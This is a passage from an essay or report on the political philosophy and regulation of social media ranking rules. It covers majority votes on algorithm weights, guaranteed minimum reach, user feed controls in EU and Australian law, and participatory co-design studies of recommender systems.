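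However, the all-subjected principle may be broader than it looks. Arrhenius argues that South African law binds people who live in Sweden, in the sense that they could be prosecuted if they went to South Africa and broke it. By the same reasoning, Facebook's rules bind anyone who could open an account. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, so that being bound by a rule is one way of being affected by it. This seems right for ranking, which can seriously harm people without requiring them to do anything.

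### Who chooses the choosers?

Both principles become more demanding when a platform operates in many countries. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, argues that letting neighbours decide things together made sense when people mostly dealt with others nearby. Now that people and states regularly affect others far away, both principles would extend the vote across borders. Dahl had already quoted a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections.

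A single worldwide vote could still treat small countries badly. Suppose a platform has 100 million users in one country and 5 million in another, and proposes a hostility classifier that works well in the larger country's language and poorly in the smaller one's. If everyone votes and 55 per cent of users in the larger country support it, it passes by 55 million to 50 million even if everyone in the smaller country votes against it. Separate national votes would prevent this, but posts cross borders, and emigrants often read and write in both countries.

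Goodin suggests a federal arrangement for states, in which distant people vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. On a platform, speakers of each language might similarly decide how the classifier treats that language, while all users decide the weights that apply to every post.

But somebody would first have to decide which questions belong to which group. This is the boundary problem, the problem of who should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision. A vote cannot solve it, because before any vote someone must decide who may take part. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes. Arrhenius is more hopeful, because democracy can mean an ideal of how to distribute power fairly as well as a method of voting. An ideal such as the all-affected principle can identify the right group without a prior vote,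 if there are good arguments for the ideal.

Valentini doubts that any single principle can settle who should decide. Rejected suitors have a lot at stake in someone's choice of spouse, as job applicants do in a university's choice of lecturer, but neither group should take part in the decision. Likewise, a spammer is affected by a platform's spam rule and subject to it, perhaps more than anyone else, but has no good claim to help write it. For Valentini, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and the values at stake in it. The interests of those affected often matter more to how deciders should reason than to who should decide.

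A vote is also only one form of influence. Fung and Gray mention others, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a requirement that decision-makers review how their choices affect people. These may suit people who are rarely but severely affected by a ranking rule. A vote on Google's ranking rule would have done little to help Costeja González, who needed someone to consider his complaint.

A company, regulator or court must still draw up the first list of participants without a vote, but it can at least publish its reasons and let people it has left out challenge them. The same applies to any body that claims to represent others, since someone has to speak for the public at large as well as for users, an issue Kettemann and Schulz (2023) raise in *How to Integrate Public Values into Private Orders*.

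### Power, knowledge and fair disagreement

The case for letting people share in a decision needs more than their having a stake in it. Aytac argues that no political, social or economic elite should control how the public forms its opinions, and that ranking gives a few companies a large part of that control. Aytac objects to this power even when a feed favours no party. If a company makes its feed mirror what users already like, opinions get attention roughly in proportion to their existing support, which is one kind of equality. But unpopular opinions then have less chance of winning people over, and that chance is also part of political equality. A company has no special standing to choose between these kinds of equality for a whole society.

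Aytac considers several ways to reduce this power without democratic control. Breaking up the companies would split the large shared audience that makes their platforms useful for public debate, and corporations would still own the pieces. Letting people buy their own algorithms could leave them with too little in common. Direct government control would let politicians influence how visible their critics are. Aytac therefore proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with power over each large platform's algorithms. The boards would represent all citizens, because even people without accounts have an interest in healthy public debate.

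This argument supports binding authority, since a company that merely consults people keeps the power Aytac objects to. In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) similarly complains that laws imposing procedures and reporting duties on platforms address how platforms govern but not who governs them. The argument from power applies to large social networks and search engines, but not obviously to a navigation app, whose effects on Leonia had little to do with public opinion. It also gives little reason to expect better decisions, and Aytac accepts that citizens would not automatically choose better algorithms.

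One argument for letting affected people decide is that they know about harms that designers miss. The American philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Stray and colleagues found that designers tend to notice problems that affect people like themselves. Speakers of a dialect could tell designers which friendly phrases a hostility classifier mistakes for insults.

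Dewey's comparison also shows that this argument gives users little authority. It entitles the wearer to a hearing, and perhaps to an explanation if the shoemaker ignores her, but it does not put her in charge of the workshop. People also don't always know that a ranking rule is hurting them. Aytac points out that most citizens can't tell whether the current flow of information puts them at a disadvantage, because they have never seen the alternatives. A creator whose audience shrinks may not know whether the cause is the algorithm or a month of dull posts. Designers would need both people's testimony and data on who lost reach after each change.

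Two well-informed users may disagree about whether a feed should put civility ahead of blunt political argument, without either being mistaken. According to the argument from legitimacy, they can still accept a decision made by a fair procedure, because it treats them as equals and lets the loser try again later. The decision then has authority even over people who disagree with it, although this doesn't show that the winning side was right. That authority is provisional and depends on whether the procedure was fair, which people may also dispute.

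### Can a fair vote make a ranking rule right?

Suppose a platform holds a vote in a region where 8 per cent of its users write in a minority dialect. Everyone may speak, the dialect speakers make their case, and the votes are counted honestly. Seventy per cent of users vote to multiply the score of every dialect post by 0.4 because they find such posts hard to read. In the earlier two-post example, the bus-route explainer scored 1.32 and the angry post 0.65 under the second set of weights. If the explainer is written in dialect, its score falls to about 0.53 and the angry post ranks first.

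Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes might reverse the result. If all the dialect speakers were among the 30 per cent who voted against, the proposal would fail if each of their votes counted as more than six. But they might have a good objection even if all votes counted equally.

Whether the vote answers that objection depends on whether agreement makes a rule right, gives evidence that it is right, or only makes it permissible to impose. Habermas's discourse ethics comes closest to saying that agreement makes a rule right, but it requires the agreement of everyone affected. The dialect speakers took part in the discussion and were not persuaded, so on his view winning the vote does not make the rule valid. If they had freely accepted it after a full hearing, Habermas would have much less ground for objecting. A critic might still worry that they accepted it only because they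 had grown used to having few readers.

Under contractualism, as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon presents it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. The test compares individuals' objections rather than adding up many people's small benefits. Suppose users vote for a rule that shows dialect posts to fewer people. A dialect speaker can object that the rule takes away most of her readers and treats her language as inferior. Without it, a member of the majority can object only to scrolling past a post now and then. Her objection is much stronger, so the rule is probably wrong however many people voted for it. Discussion before the vote still matters because it can show how the rule would harm her.

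Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or agrees to, so for them a vote can at most be evidence of what is true. A result from the French mathematician Condorcet shows how much the quality of that evidence depends on the voters. If 10,001 people judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has only a 49 per cent chance, it will be wrong just as often. A shared prejudice against the dialect could easily push voters below half, and people who read the same feed are unlikely to judge independently. The majority would also benefit from the rule, and by Rawls's tests that is a reason to trust its judgment less.

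In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund defends a view between these, which he calls epistemic proceduralism. He argues that fairness alone cannot give a vote its authority, because tossing a coin is also fair. A vote has authority when the procedure tends to reach better decisions than chance would, and when the case for using it could be accepted from every reasonable point of view. The outcome can then be binding even when it is wrong. Similarly, if a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer still may not let the prisoner go.

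Applied to a platform, Estlund's view might permit the company to demote the dialect posts while the people who wrote them campaign for another vote. But that depends on how good the decisions made by voting have been. If majorities usually make bad decisions about minority languages, a coin flip might do better, and votes on such questions would lose their authority. Estlund's theory is also about states, so a company would have to show that a vote of its users deserves comparable respect.

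None of these four views holds that 70 per cent support makes the demotion right. Estlund's comes closest to supporting the majority, but even under his view the losers can say the decision was a mistake. A platform that took this seriously would let people appeal and set a date for reconsidering the rule. Aytac would let courts review citizens' decisions for discrimination against protected groups or unacceptable limits on free speech. That might help the dialect speakers, but only if the law protected them as a group or treated demotion as a limit on speech.

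The second possibility has some philosophical support. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that demoting a post needs justification, just as removing it does, because a speaker whom almost nobody can find is hardly better off than one whose post has been removed. This argument does not entitle everyone to a large audience, since other people are free to ignore them.

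### A guaranteed minimum audience

One way to protect the dialect speakers would be to guarantee them some reach whatever the majority decided. In *Democracy Needs Reach*, Brown (2026) proposes such a guarantee for political speech. Brown starts from the idea that citizens should have equal opportunity to influence politics by informal means, such as persuasion, as well as by voting. As evidence that attention on social media is very unequal, Brown cites a study of Twitter in which the top 20 per cent of users had more than 96 per cent of all followers and received 93 per cent of retweets.

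Brown's remedy is a "recommendation floor", a minimum number of times the platform must show a person's political posts to others. In an illustrative version, each verified account is guaranteed 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week, or 5,000 views in all. The system would choose the audience by interest and place, so a post in Japanese about bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who follow local politics or cycling. Verification would limit each person to one account, and posts that broke the platform's rules would not qualify.

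The illustrative figures would be hard to sustain if many people used the guarantee. If every user claimed the full allowance, the average user would have to see at least 5,000 such posts a week, or about 714 a day. If one user in fifty did so, the average would be 100 a week, or about 14 a day. Brown presents the numbers only as an example and says that researchers would need platform data and simulations to set real ones. Still, it is awkward to call a guarantee an equal right if it works only while most people don't use it.

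Brown does not say that the floor should be protected from a majority vote, but the argument offers a reason to protect it. Brown compares unequal reach to giving less weight to the votes of people who seldom go to the polls. Few democrats would let a majority adopt such a scheme, because it would take away the equal standing that made the majority's decision fair. If some chance to be heard is just as necessary for a fair vote, a majority should not be able to abolish that either. It might still vote on the number of views, though a court might then have to stop it from setting the number at one.

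With the floor on reach, dialect speakers could still get a post about school funding to a few hundred people, probably including others who read the dialect. The floor would not help them share a recipe or a song, because Brown limits it to political speech. A hostile majority might also try to get around it by changing which posts qualify. Brown considers a ceiling on reach too, but does not defend one, partly because it could stop a video of police brutality from spreading.

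Users might object that the floor would force them to see posts they don't want. Brown replies that they could still scroll past posts and block accounts, and that current feeds already show them many posts they didn't choose. This is a fair answer if there are few unwanted posts, but it is much less convincing if there are 714 a day.

### Expertise, ownership and leaving

People often object to sharing these decisions because ranking needs expertise. Engineers do know far more than most users about predicting replies, but not about how much a reply is worth. Estlund's general answer to rule by experts is that someone may be right without being entitled to be the boss. Expertise does help in judging whether a rule will work. After Li and Gao's simulation, for example, an expert could have warned voters that new weights alone would do little against low-credibility sources.

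Aytac suggests that citizens specify the effects they want, let experts build the system, and then check the results. Without understanding a classifier's code, they could ask, for example, whether it makes mistakes equally often for different groups. A model that even experts cannot explain is as much a problem for a company's board as for its users.

Companies may object that the platforms belong to them. The philosophers Andrew Cohen and Andrew Cohen compare a platform to a shopping mall, whose owners may keep out political campaigners to preserve a certain atmosphere. Brown replies that owners' rights depend partly on how their property is used. A café owner may not turn customers away because of their race, even though people may choose whom to invite into their living room. Large platforms resemble the café because so much public discussion takes place on them. The comparison supports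 some limits on owners, but a duty not to discriminate demands much less of owners than a duty to let customers run the café.

US law may give the companies a further defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own content standards to a feed, but it did not decide whether every ranking algorithm counts as speech. Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, but it relied on this point to let a lawsuit over them go ahead.

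Brown thinks that choosing what to predict can express a view, as a newspaper editor might by printing only what readers find engaging, though some scholars reply that recommenders only predict behaviour and so express nothing. If Brown is right, a law requiring a user vote could infringe a company's right to speak. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* raises a practical objection, arguing that most of the legal mandates under consideration would probably do more harm than good. A company could still hold a binding vote voluntarily, but it could probably abandon the arrangement later, which is the risk described in the argument from power.

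The remaining objection, that people who dislike a ranking rule can leave, holds fairly well for a music service, where a listener can switch and lose little. It holds less well where the value of a service depends on who else uses it. Brown compares offering people another outlet to sending someone who wants to speak in the busiest square to an empty park on the edge of town. A dialect speaker who moves to a smaller platform may find a ranking rule that suits her better, but not the neighbours she wanted to tell about the bus routes. Leaving is not an option for people who never joined, and a resident of Leonia could delete every navigation app on her phone without reducing the traffic outside her house.

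## Can each user simply set their own values?

The user in Vienna could avoid many of these disputes if she could set the comment weight for her own feed only. She could put the bus-route explainer first while her neighbour kept the angry post at the top, and neither would have to outvote the other. Several companies now give users some control over their feeds, but few let them change the weights.

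### What each control lets a person decide

The oldest control is choosing whom to follow. It matters less now because the main feed on most large apps consists mostly of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A text about Threads (Meta's app for short posts) in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* dates the change to 2016 for YouTube and 2023 for X and Threads. It concedes that "our sense of agency gets smaller" as software gets better at predicting what people want. Newer controls restore some of that agency, to varying degrees.

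| Control | What the user decides | What someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic settings | Which listed subjects to see more or less of | The list, and which posts belong to each subject |
| Plain-language instructions | Anything she can put into words | How the software interprets the words and how much they count |
| Feed reset | When the software should disregard her past behaviour | How it starts learning again |
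| Choice between ranking rules | Which of the available rules orders her feed | Which rules are available |
| Third-party feed | Whose ranking rule to use | The rule itself, unless its maker lets her adjust it |
| Personal agent | Her own goals and standards, in conversation | The language model behind the agent, and which posts it can reach |

Meta's apps offer the first two. Since December 2025, all US users of Instagram have had a panel where they can add or remove interest categories and watch sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). In October 2026, Facebook began accepting written prompts for its main feed and its short videos, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Users who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may also get follow-up questions,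 which they can answer in their own words. A large language model interprets the answers, and Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session. But Meta combines the answers with existing signals such as viewing behaviour, and its announcement gave no formula for how much the answers count, as Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026) notes.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders write the whole ranking rule. When someone opens a custom feed, the app fetches a list of posts from the feed maker's server and displays them in that order. A feed maker can therefore use the network's posts and reach its users without persuading the company to adopt anything, which removes the obstacle that one Slashdot reader saw in X's open code. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, calls networks of this type "a useful live experiment" in separating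 a social network from the ranking of its content.

MySky, a custom feed on Bluesky, comes closest to letting people set the weights. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), a sympathetic account by a peacebuilder, reports that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August. Users choose where posts come from: accounts they follow, posts those accounts have liked, authors and topics they have engaged with before, or popular posts elsewhere on the network. They also set the balance between predicted engagement and a "constructive" score. Classifiers raise that score for signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and lower it for generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity.

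Suppose the feed averaged the two scores, using the user's balance as the weights. The real formula may be different, and these numbers are invented. The angry post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while the explainer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If engagement gets 70 per cent of the weight, the angry post leads by 0.69 to 0.52. If it gets 40 per cent, the explainer leads by 0.64 to 0.48. The order changes at about 55 per cent, and the user can move the slider past that point whenever she likes.

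But she can't change what "constructive" means. The furious post from tenants without heating might score badly because it expresses moral outrage, even though she thinks it belongs at the top. MySky's supporters accept that anger can be constructive, but she has no way to correct the classifier if it rates this post as unconstructive. Turning up engagement would lift the tenants' post, but also every other angry one.

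A personal agent might handle that case better. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* that current recommender systems rely on surveillance, concentrate power and compromise people's agency. They suggest that language-model agents could match content to people's preferences while better respecting their privacy and autonomy. An agent could ask the user in Vienna whether she objects to all anger or only to anger stirred up for attention, then apply her answer to posts she has not seen.

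The agent would still need access to the posts, which a platform might refuse. It would also bring in its maker's values, because when she asks for "thoughtful arguments", the model has to decide what counts as thoughtful. If most people's agents ran on models from two or three companies, those companies would have much of the power that platforms have now. The gain in privacy would depend on who could read her conversations with the agent, which might reveal more about her than her clicks do.

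### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads everything about it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Several platforms now let the person tell them to stop. Trattner asks what should happen if the person later opens one related article.

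A user's instruction to show less about an illness may wear off if the software treats it as one more signal. Suppose the feed rates the user's interest in the illness at 0.8, and the instruction cuts that to 0.3. If each article they open about the illness adds 0.1, five articles will cancel the instruction without the user being told.

There are reasons to consider users' behaviour as well as their stated settings. People change their minds without updating their settings, and someone who asks for more foreign news but skips it every day may no longer want it. The software may also have misunderstood the request. But people often give an instruction because they don't trust their own reactions. Alice, in Graff's example, might ask for fewer concert advertisements so that she spends her evenings learning French. If the site treats each click on a concert as a change of mind, it will override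 her instruction when she most needs it.

Trattner proposes letting people specify which kind of request they are making. "Show less" can adapt to later behaviour, but a one-month pause should last a month, and an exclusion should last until the person lifts it, whatever they read. Trattner also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest while keeping the rest, and to know what will replace it. Existing tools fall short of this. Instagram's reset clears the recommendations and then starts learning again from behaviour, so it could rebuild the interest the person wanted to remove. TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject.

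Even a binding instruction needs a clear scope. A reader who wants fewer disaster videos may still want the local newspaper's report on a flood, so the control has to distinguish between source, subject and style of coverage. Software will sometimes get this wrong, so Trattner suggests that it show users how it has interpreted a request and let them correct it. Outsiders could test whether platforms follow the resulting instruction, for example by checking whether an excluded topic returns sooner than it should.

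### What the law guarantees

European law requires less than this. As Trattner summarises it, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain how people can influence their recommender systems. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, it must let people choose and change their preferred one directly. Article 38 requires the option without profiling that the user in Vienna already has, and it also applies to very large search engines. For that option, a platform could rank posts by overall popularity rather than by date, which might put the angry post first for everybody.

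Neither article creates a general right to a full reset, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete, permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, although the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms comply with the Act.

Australia has focused on the default feed. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026, which Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, attributes to a deal between the Labor Party and the Greens. The government had promised a scheme, described in *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed, either with personalised recommendations or with only the friends and creators they follow. The prime minister, Anthony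 Albanese, told reporters that people over 16 would have "genuine and enduring choice", according to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). An enduring choice would be a real change, since an app can have a "Following" tab and still open on recommendations every time.

However, the September draft of the law did not contain the scheme. Section 26 of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the communications minister require specified services to provide specified "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's design features work for them. The law firm Mallesons concluded in *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) that the minister would probably use this power to introduce the feed choice. The firm also thought the choice looked binary, and could not tell whether the government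 would accept finer controls instead.

Reports of the final law differ in emphasis. *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (Channel 4 News, 2026) describes the notification as a legal requirement. *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) says the vote gave the minister power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, but did not put a new button in any app. Under the draft, the duty would begin the day after a 12-month period from royal assent. The government announced a 12-month transition after the vote, so the duty should start in late 2027 or soon after. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

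Much depends on rules the minister has yet to make. GeekRadar notes that a following-only feed limits which accounts' posts appear but doesn't determine their order. A platform could still rank those posts by predicted comments and put a friend's angriest one first. According to Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill to let users opt out*, the Greens and the campaign group Teach Us Consent had wanted personalised feeds off by default. Teach Us Consent considers the final scheme consistent with that aim, but the government's description doesn't make clear which feed people get if they ignore the notification.

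### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Companies publish little about how many people use these tools. MySky's 60,000 users are a respectable number for a new feed, but they make up only about 0.15 per cent of Bluesky's accounts, which passed 40 million in late 2025 and many of which are dormant. People who join a small network partly for its custom feeds are also more likely than most people to try one. Defaults have strong effects elsewhere. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that far more employees of an American company saved for retirement once it enrolled them automatically, though they were free to opt out. A bad feed annoys people more often than a missing pension does, so more of them may change the default, but only if they know they can.

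*Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, tested whether YouTube's controls reduce unwanted recommendations. The researchers recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. For some volunteers the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and for a control group it sent nothing. The researchers then compared how often similar videos were recommended again. "Don't recommend channel" prevented about 43 per cent of the unwanted recommendations and deleting a video from the watch history 29 per cent, while "dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube replied that it does not design its controls to block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. That policy is defensible, but a person pressing "not interested" is unlikely to expect it. The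 results are four years old and predate controls that accept written instructions, which may work better.

Users' satisfaction with a control doesn't show that it works. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, even if the controls did nothing. A company that judged a slider by a satisfaction survey might therefore keep one that had no effect.

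A control that works may have mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Because the researchers assigned the feed, people who choose one might respond differently. Still, someone who switches hoping for more reliable news could get less of it.

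Better menus could help people judge such trade-offs. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory at Columbia University, proposes that users choose among audited ranking algorithms, change their settings or write their own, and compare the resulting feeds side by side. The software would also summarise what each person had engaged with and suggest which perspectives might be missing. These are ideas for discussion, and someone would have to decide which perspectives count as missing. But comparing feeds would partly address Aytac's complaint that people can't judge a feed without having seen the alternatives.

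### Harms that a personal setting cannot reach

Some harms come from what other people see. Suppose a false rumour about a bus driver spreads in a town of 1,000 users, and 100 of them have chosen a feed that filters it out. Those 100 are better informed, but the other 900 may still see the rumour. Changing the driver's own feed would only spare the driver from reading it. Costeja González and the residents of Leonia were in much the same position.

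Other people's settings also affect which posts get written. Suppose a local politician can write either an angry post or an explanatory one. The default feed shows the angry version to half its users and the explanatory version to a tenth, and a "constructive" feed does the reverse. If 900 people keep the default and 100 switch, the angry version reaches 460 people and the explanatory one 140. The politician therefore has an incentive to keep writing angry posts, and the 100 who switched will find fewer explanations to read. In this example, the incentive reverses only when more than half of the users switch. Individual choices can improve what gets written only if a great many people make them, and most people keep the default.

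The law can treat such harms separately, as the Digital Services Act does with risks to elections and fundamental rights. Commentators at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) doubted in September that Australia's duty of care would cover these risks in practice. If they are right, Australians will gain a choice over their own feeds and protection from serious harm to individuals, but little protection from a ranking rule's effects on public debate.

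Controls could even add to the harm. A user might ask for more posts mocking a teacher, and a system that provided them would help build their audience. And if everyone's feed followed a different rule, people might find it harder to tell what their neighbours had seen or thought. Being able to tell is one of the six conditions for reflected judgment.

### The case for personal choice

A liberal can accept all this and still prefer personal controls for most purposes. People want different amounts of anger, celebrity gossip and politics, and a collective rule imposes some people's preferences on others. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, defended the feed choice on similar grounds. Nukta reported her as saying that many people would want the algorithm, but that companies should offer them the choice. Arrhenius's point about lewd books also supports personal controls, since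 disliking what other people read doesn't entitle anyone to a say over it.

The dialect vote illustrates the advantage. Suppose a dialect post reaches 20 per cent of its potential readers at its normal rank and 5 per cent when demoted. Demoting it for everyone leaves the writer with 50 readers out of a potential 1,000. If the 70 per cent who dislike dialect posts demote them only in their own feeds, the writer keeps 35 readers from that group and 60 from the rest, or 95 in all, nearly twice as many as under the vote. The other dialect speakers can still find the post as easily as before.

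The writer has still lost more than half of the original 200 readers. But each reader who turned dialect down decided only what they themselves would read, and as Brown says, people are free to ignore a speaker. The writer therefore has a weaker complaint against them than against a majority that hides the post from people who want it. The complaint is stronger if the platform demotes dialect by default, because most of the lost readers will then not have chosen to turn it down.

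Personal choice therefore suits decisions that mainly affect the person making them, such as how to balance sport and politics or how long to pause a topic. It suits decisions about how to treat a false rumour much less well. Even on matters of taste, some decisions have to be shared, because somebody must choose which options to offer and define "constructive". Somebody must also choose a single feed for the millions of people who never open the settings, even though they want different things from it. Trattner says better controls cannot make that feed safe.

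## How can many people's values be combined into one ranking rule?

Before people can help choose a platform's default ranking rule, they have to express their values in a form engineers can use. Several groups of researchers have held workshops to help people do this. Someone must then combine the results. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings has all the properties most people would ask of it.

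### Designing with the people affected

Co-design means designing a product with the people who will use it or be affected by it. It is closely related to participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way for workers to influence their jobs and workplaces. Early projects supported trade unions, and their aim was political as well as practical, because workers wanted some power over technology that managers would otherwise have chosen for them.

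Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, describe a range of ways to involve users. The weakest is consultation, in which designers informally ask people what they think. Stronger versions let people contribute to decisions, or guide the design process and perhaps set its agenda. The strongest is co-production, in which users have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes. If a platform wanted to change the weight of a comment, it might consult users by surveying them about angry posts. Under co-production, the users on the design team could refuse to release the new weight.

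Ekstrand and colleagues want recommender systems to move towards that end of the range, an approach they call participatory recommendation. Users, creators and other affected people would join the designers in one team, where the designers would contribute their expertise but no longer have the final say. The team would first ask whether anyone needs a recommender at all. It would then choose which data to use, which items qualify and what counts as success, and would keep reviewing the system after launch.

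One of their cases concerns schoolteachers looking for nonfiction for their pupils. Children seem to learn more from "authentic" texts, such as newspaper articles, written for real readers rather than for the classroom. The teachers the researchers interviewed could not find what they wanted on Google, which often led them to paywalled articles. They were interested in a recommender that would match texts to pupils' interests, filter them by reading level and find free material that fitted the curriculum.

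A conventional team could take that list and build the tool without further help from the teachers. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that the teachers should also help choose the machine-learning objectives and the tests, because they know best what works in their classrooms. For example, a team that counted clicks might favor an article with an exciting headline that a teacher might consider a failure because half the class couldn't read it.

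The reported work with these teachers consisted of interviews, which are closer to consultation than to the shared control the paper recommends. Even full co-production with teachers could leave out the children. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) use the term "downstream stakeholders" for people like these children, who are affected by what a recommender's users choose. Burke and colleagues found too little guidance on how to evaluate a recommender for several groups at once.

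Ekstrand and colleagues accept that much of the method is not yet worked out. Involving users in evaluation is especially hard. A musician can check whether her song appears in one list of recommendations, but checking whether the system treats new musicians fairly requires statistics covering many lists, which even experienced designers find difficult to interpret. The researchers expect participatory recommendation to start with small systems, since no workshop can represent everyone who uses a global platform.

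### Turning values into measures

In *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) describes trying co-design at Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid whose website uses recommender systems. Seven to ten staff from the editorial, technical, business and strategy teams attended each of four two-hour sessions. They discussed the recommenders' purpose and designed ways to measure whether the recommenders achieved it. The researchers then applied simplified versions of these measures to the newspaper's public dataset, and the staff judged the results.

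They had particular trouble defining newsworthiness. They did not want soft news at the top of the home page, "even if the dog is really cute," so they defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, such as politics and business, in a set of recommendations. But when they saw the graphs, they asked whether weather and crime counted as hard news, and then decided their definition was wrong. They had meant news about whatever mattered at that moment. For example, drones had been a niche subject until people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen.

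An editor could keep a list of topics that currently matter, but the participants were adamant that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would do it. They suggested using AI instead, although they had also asked for measures they could fully understand.

The measure of niche interest failed in a more useful way. The researchers counted an article as niche if it was in the bottom quarter by page views, and a participant objected that "maybe the article wasn't clicked a lot because it was just bad". Vrijenhoek had kept the definition crude on purpose, and found that people could explain what they meant more easily once they had something to criticise. If that is generally true, a single workshop is unlikely to produce a good measure, because participants need to see a first attempt fail.

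Ekstra Bladet's editors and engineers tried to turn values into measures together, unlike their counterparts at the Dutch broadcaster NPO, and several said it was the first time they had talked to colleagues from the other department. But no readers took part. Some staff said that giving political parties equal coverage was not their job, and readers might have disagreed. Vrijenhoek points out that a recommender that reflects editors' values does not necessarily benefit society.

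HERMES, a Slovak research project, worked with an online retail business and also brought in people from outside the company. Kompan (2026) describes this work in *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*. Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale. The researchers used each group's top ten to write scenarios for three-hour workshops, with separate sessions for business staff, external stakeholders and developers.

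The business staff emphasised the organisation's goals, while the outsiders emphasised users and society. Developers favoured values they could build into software and measure. KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a summary by the research team, gives transparency, accuracy and explainability as examples. These findings come from one company, but the builders of the Chinese local-services app had treated novelty in much the same way. Developers may therefore leave out values that matter greatly to outsiders.

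The project's main product is a checklist of 23 requirements, such as letting users edit what the system has inferred about them. Kompan tried it on Booking.com and found six requirements met and eight unmet. He reached no verdict on the other nine, including whether the company checks if its recommendations disadvantage any groups. Judging some requirements takes information that companies don't publish, so outsiders could not easily use the list to hold a company to account. The checklist also includes novelty, diversity and attention to long-term tastes but doesn't rank them by importance, which leaves open how much relevance a ranking rule should give up for a little more novelty.

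### Models that vote on people's behalf

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried to turn people's judgments into a working rule without relying on engineers to interpret them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and a fifth of the recipient organisations ended up with 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves time, but donors are often in wealthier areas. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, so somebody had to decide how much extra driving a needier recipient was worth.

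Over a year, 23 participants worked on that question, with one couple counted as a single participant. They included all the staff who oversaw the matching, plus volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. The researchers had used earlier interviews to list eight factors, including driving time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and said which one in each pair should get the food.

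Software used these answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. In an invented example, one volunteer adds 3 points for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtracts 1 for every five minutes of driving. A pantry 30 minutes away in an area with 40 per cent poverty scores 12 − 6 = 6, and one five minutes away in an area with 10 per cent poverty scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the farther pantry comes first. If another volunteer gives poverty the same weight but subtracts 2 points for every five minutes, the scores are 0 and 1, and the nearer pantry comes first. The statistical model allows for some randomness, since people don't always decide close cases the same way.

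The participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues hoped that moving between rules and cases would bring people closer to reflective equilibrium. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then tested that principle in the next round of comparisons.

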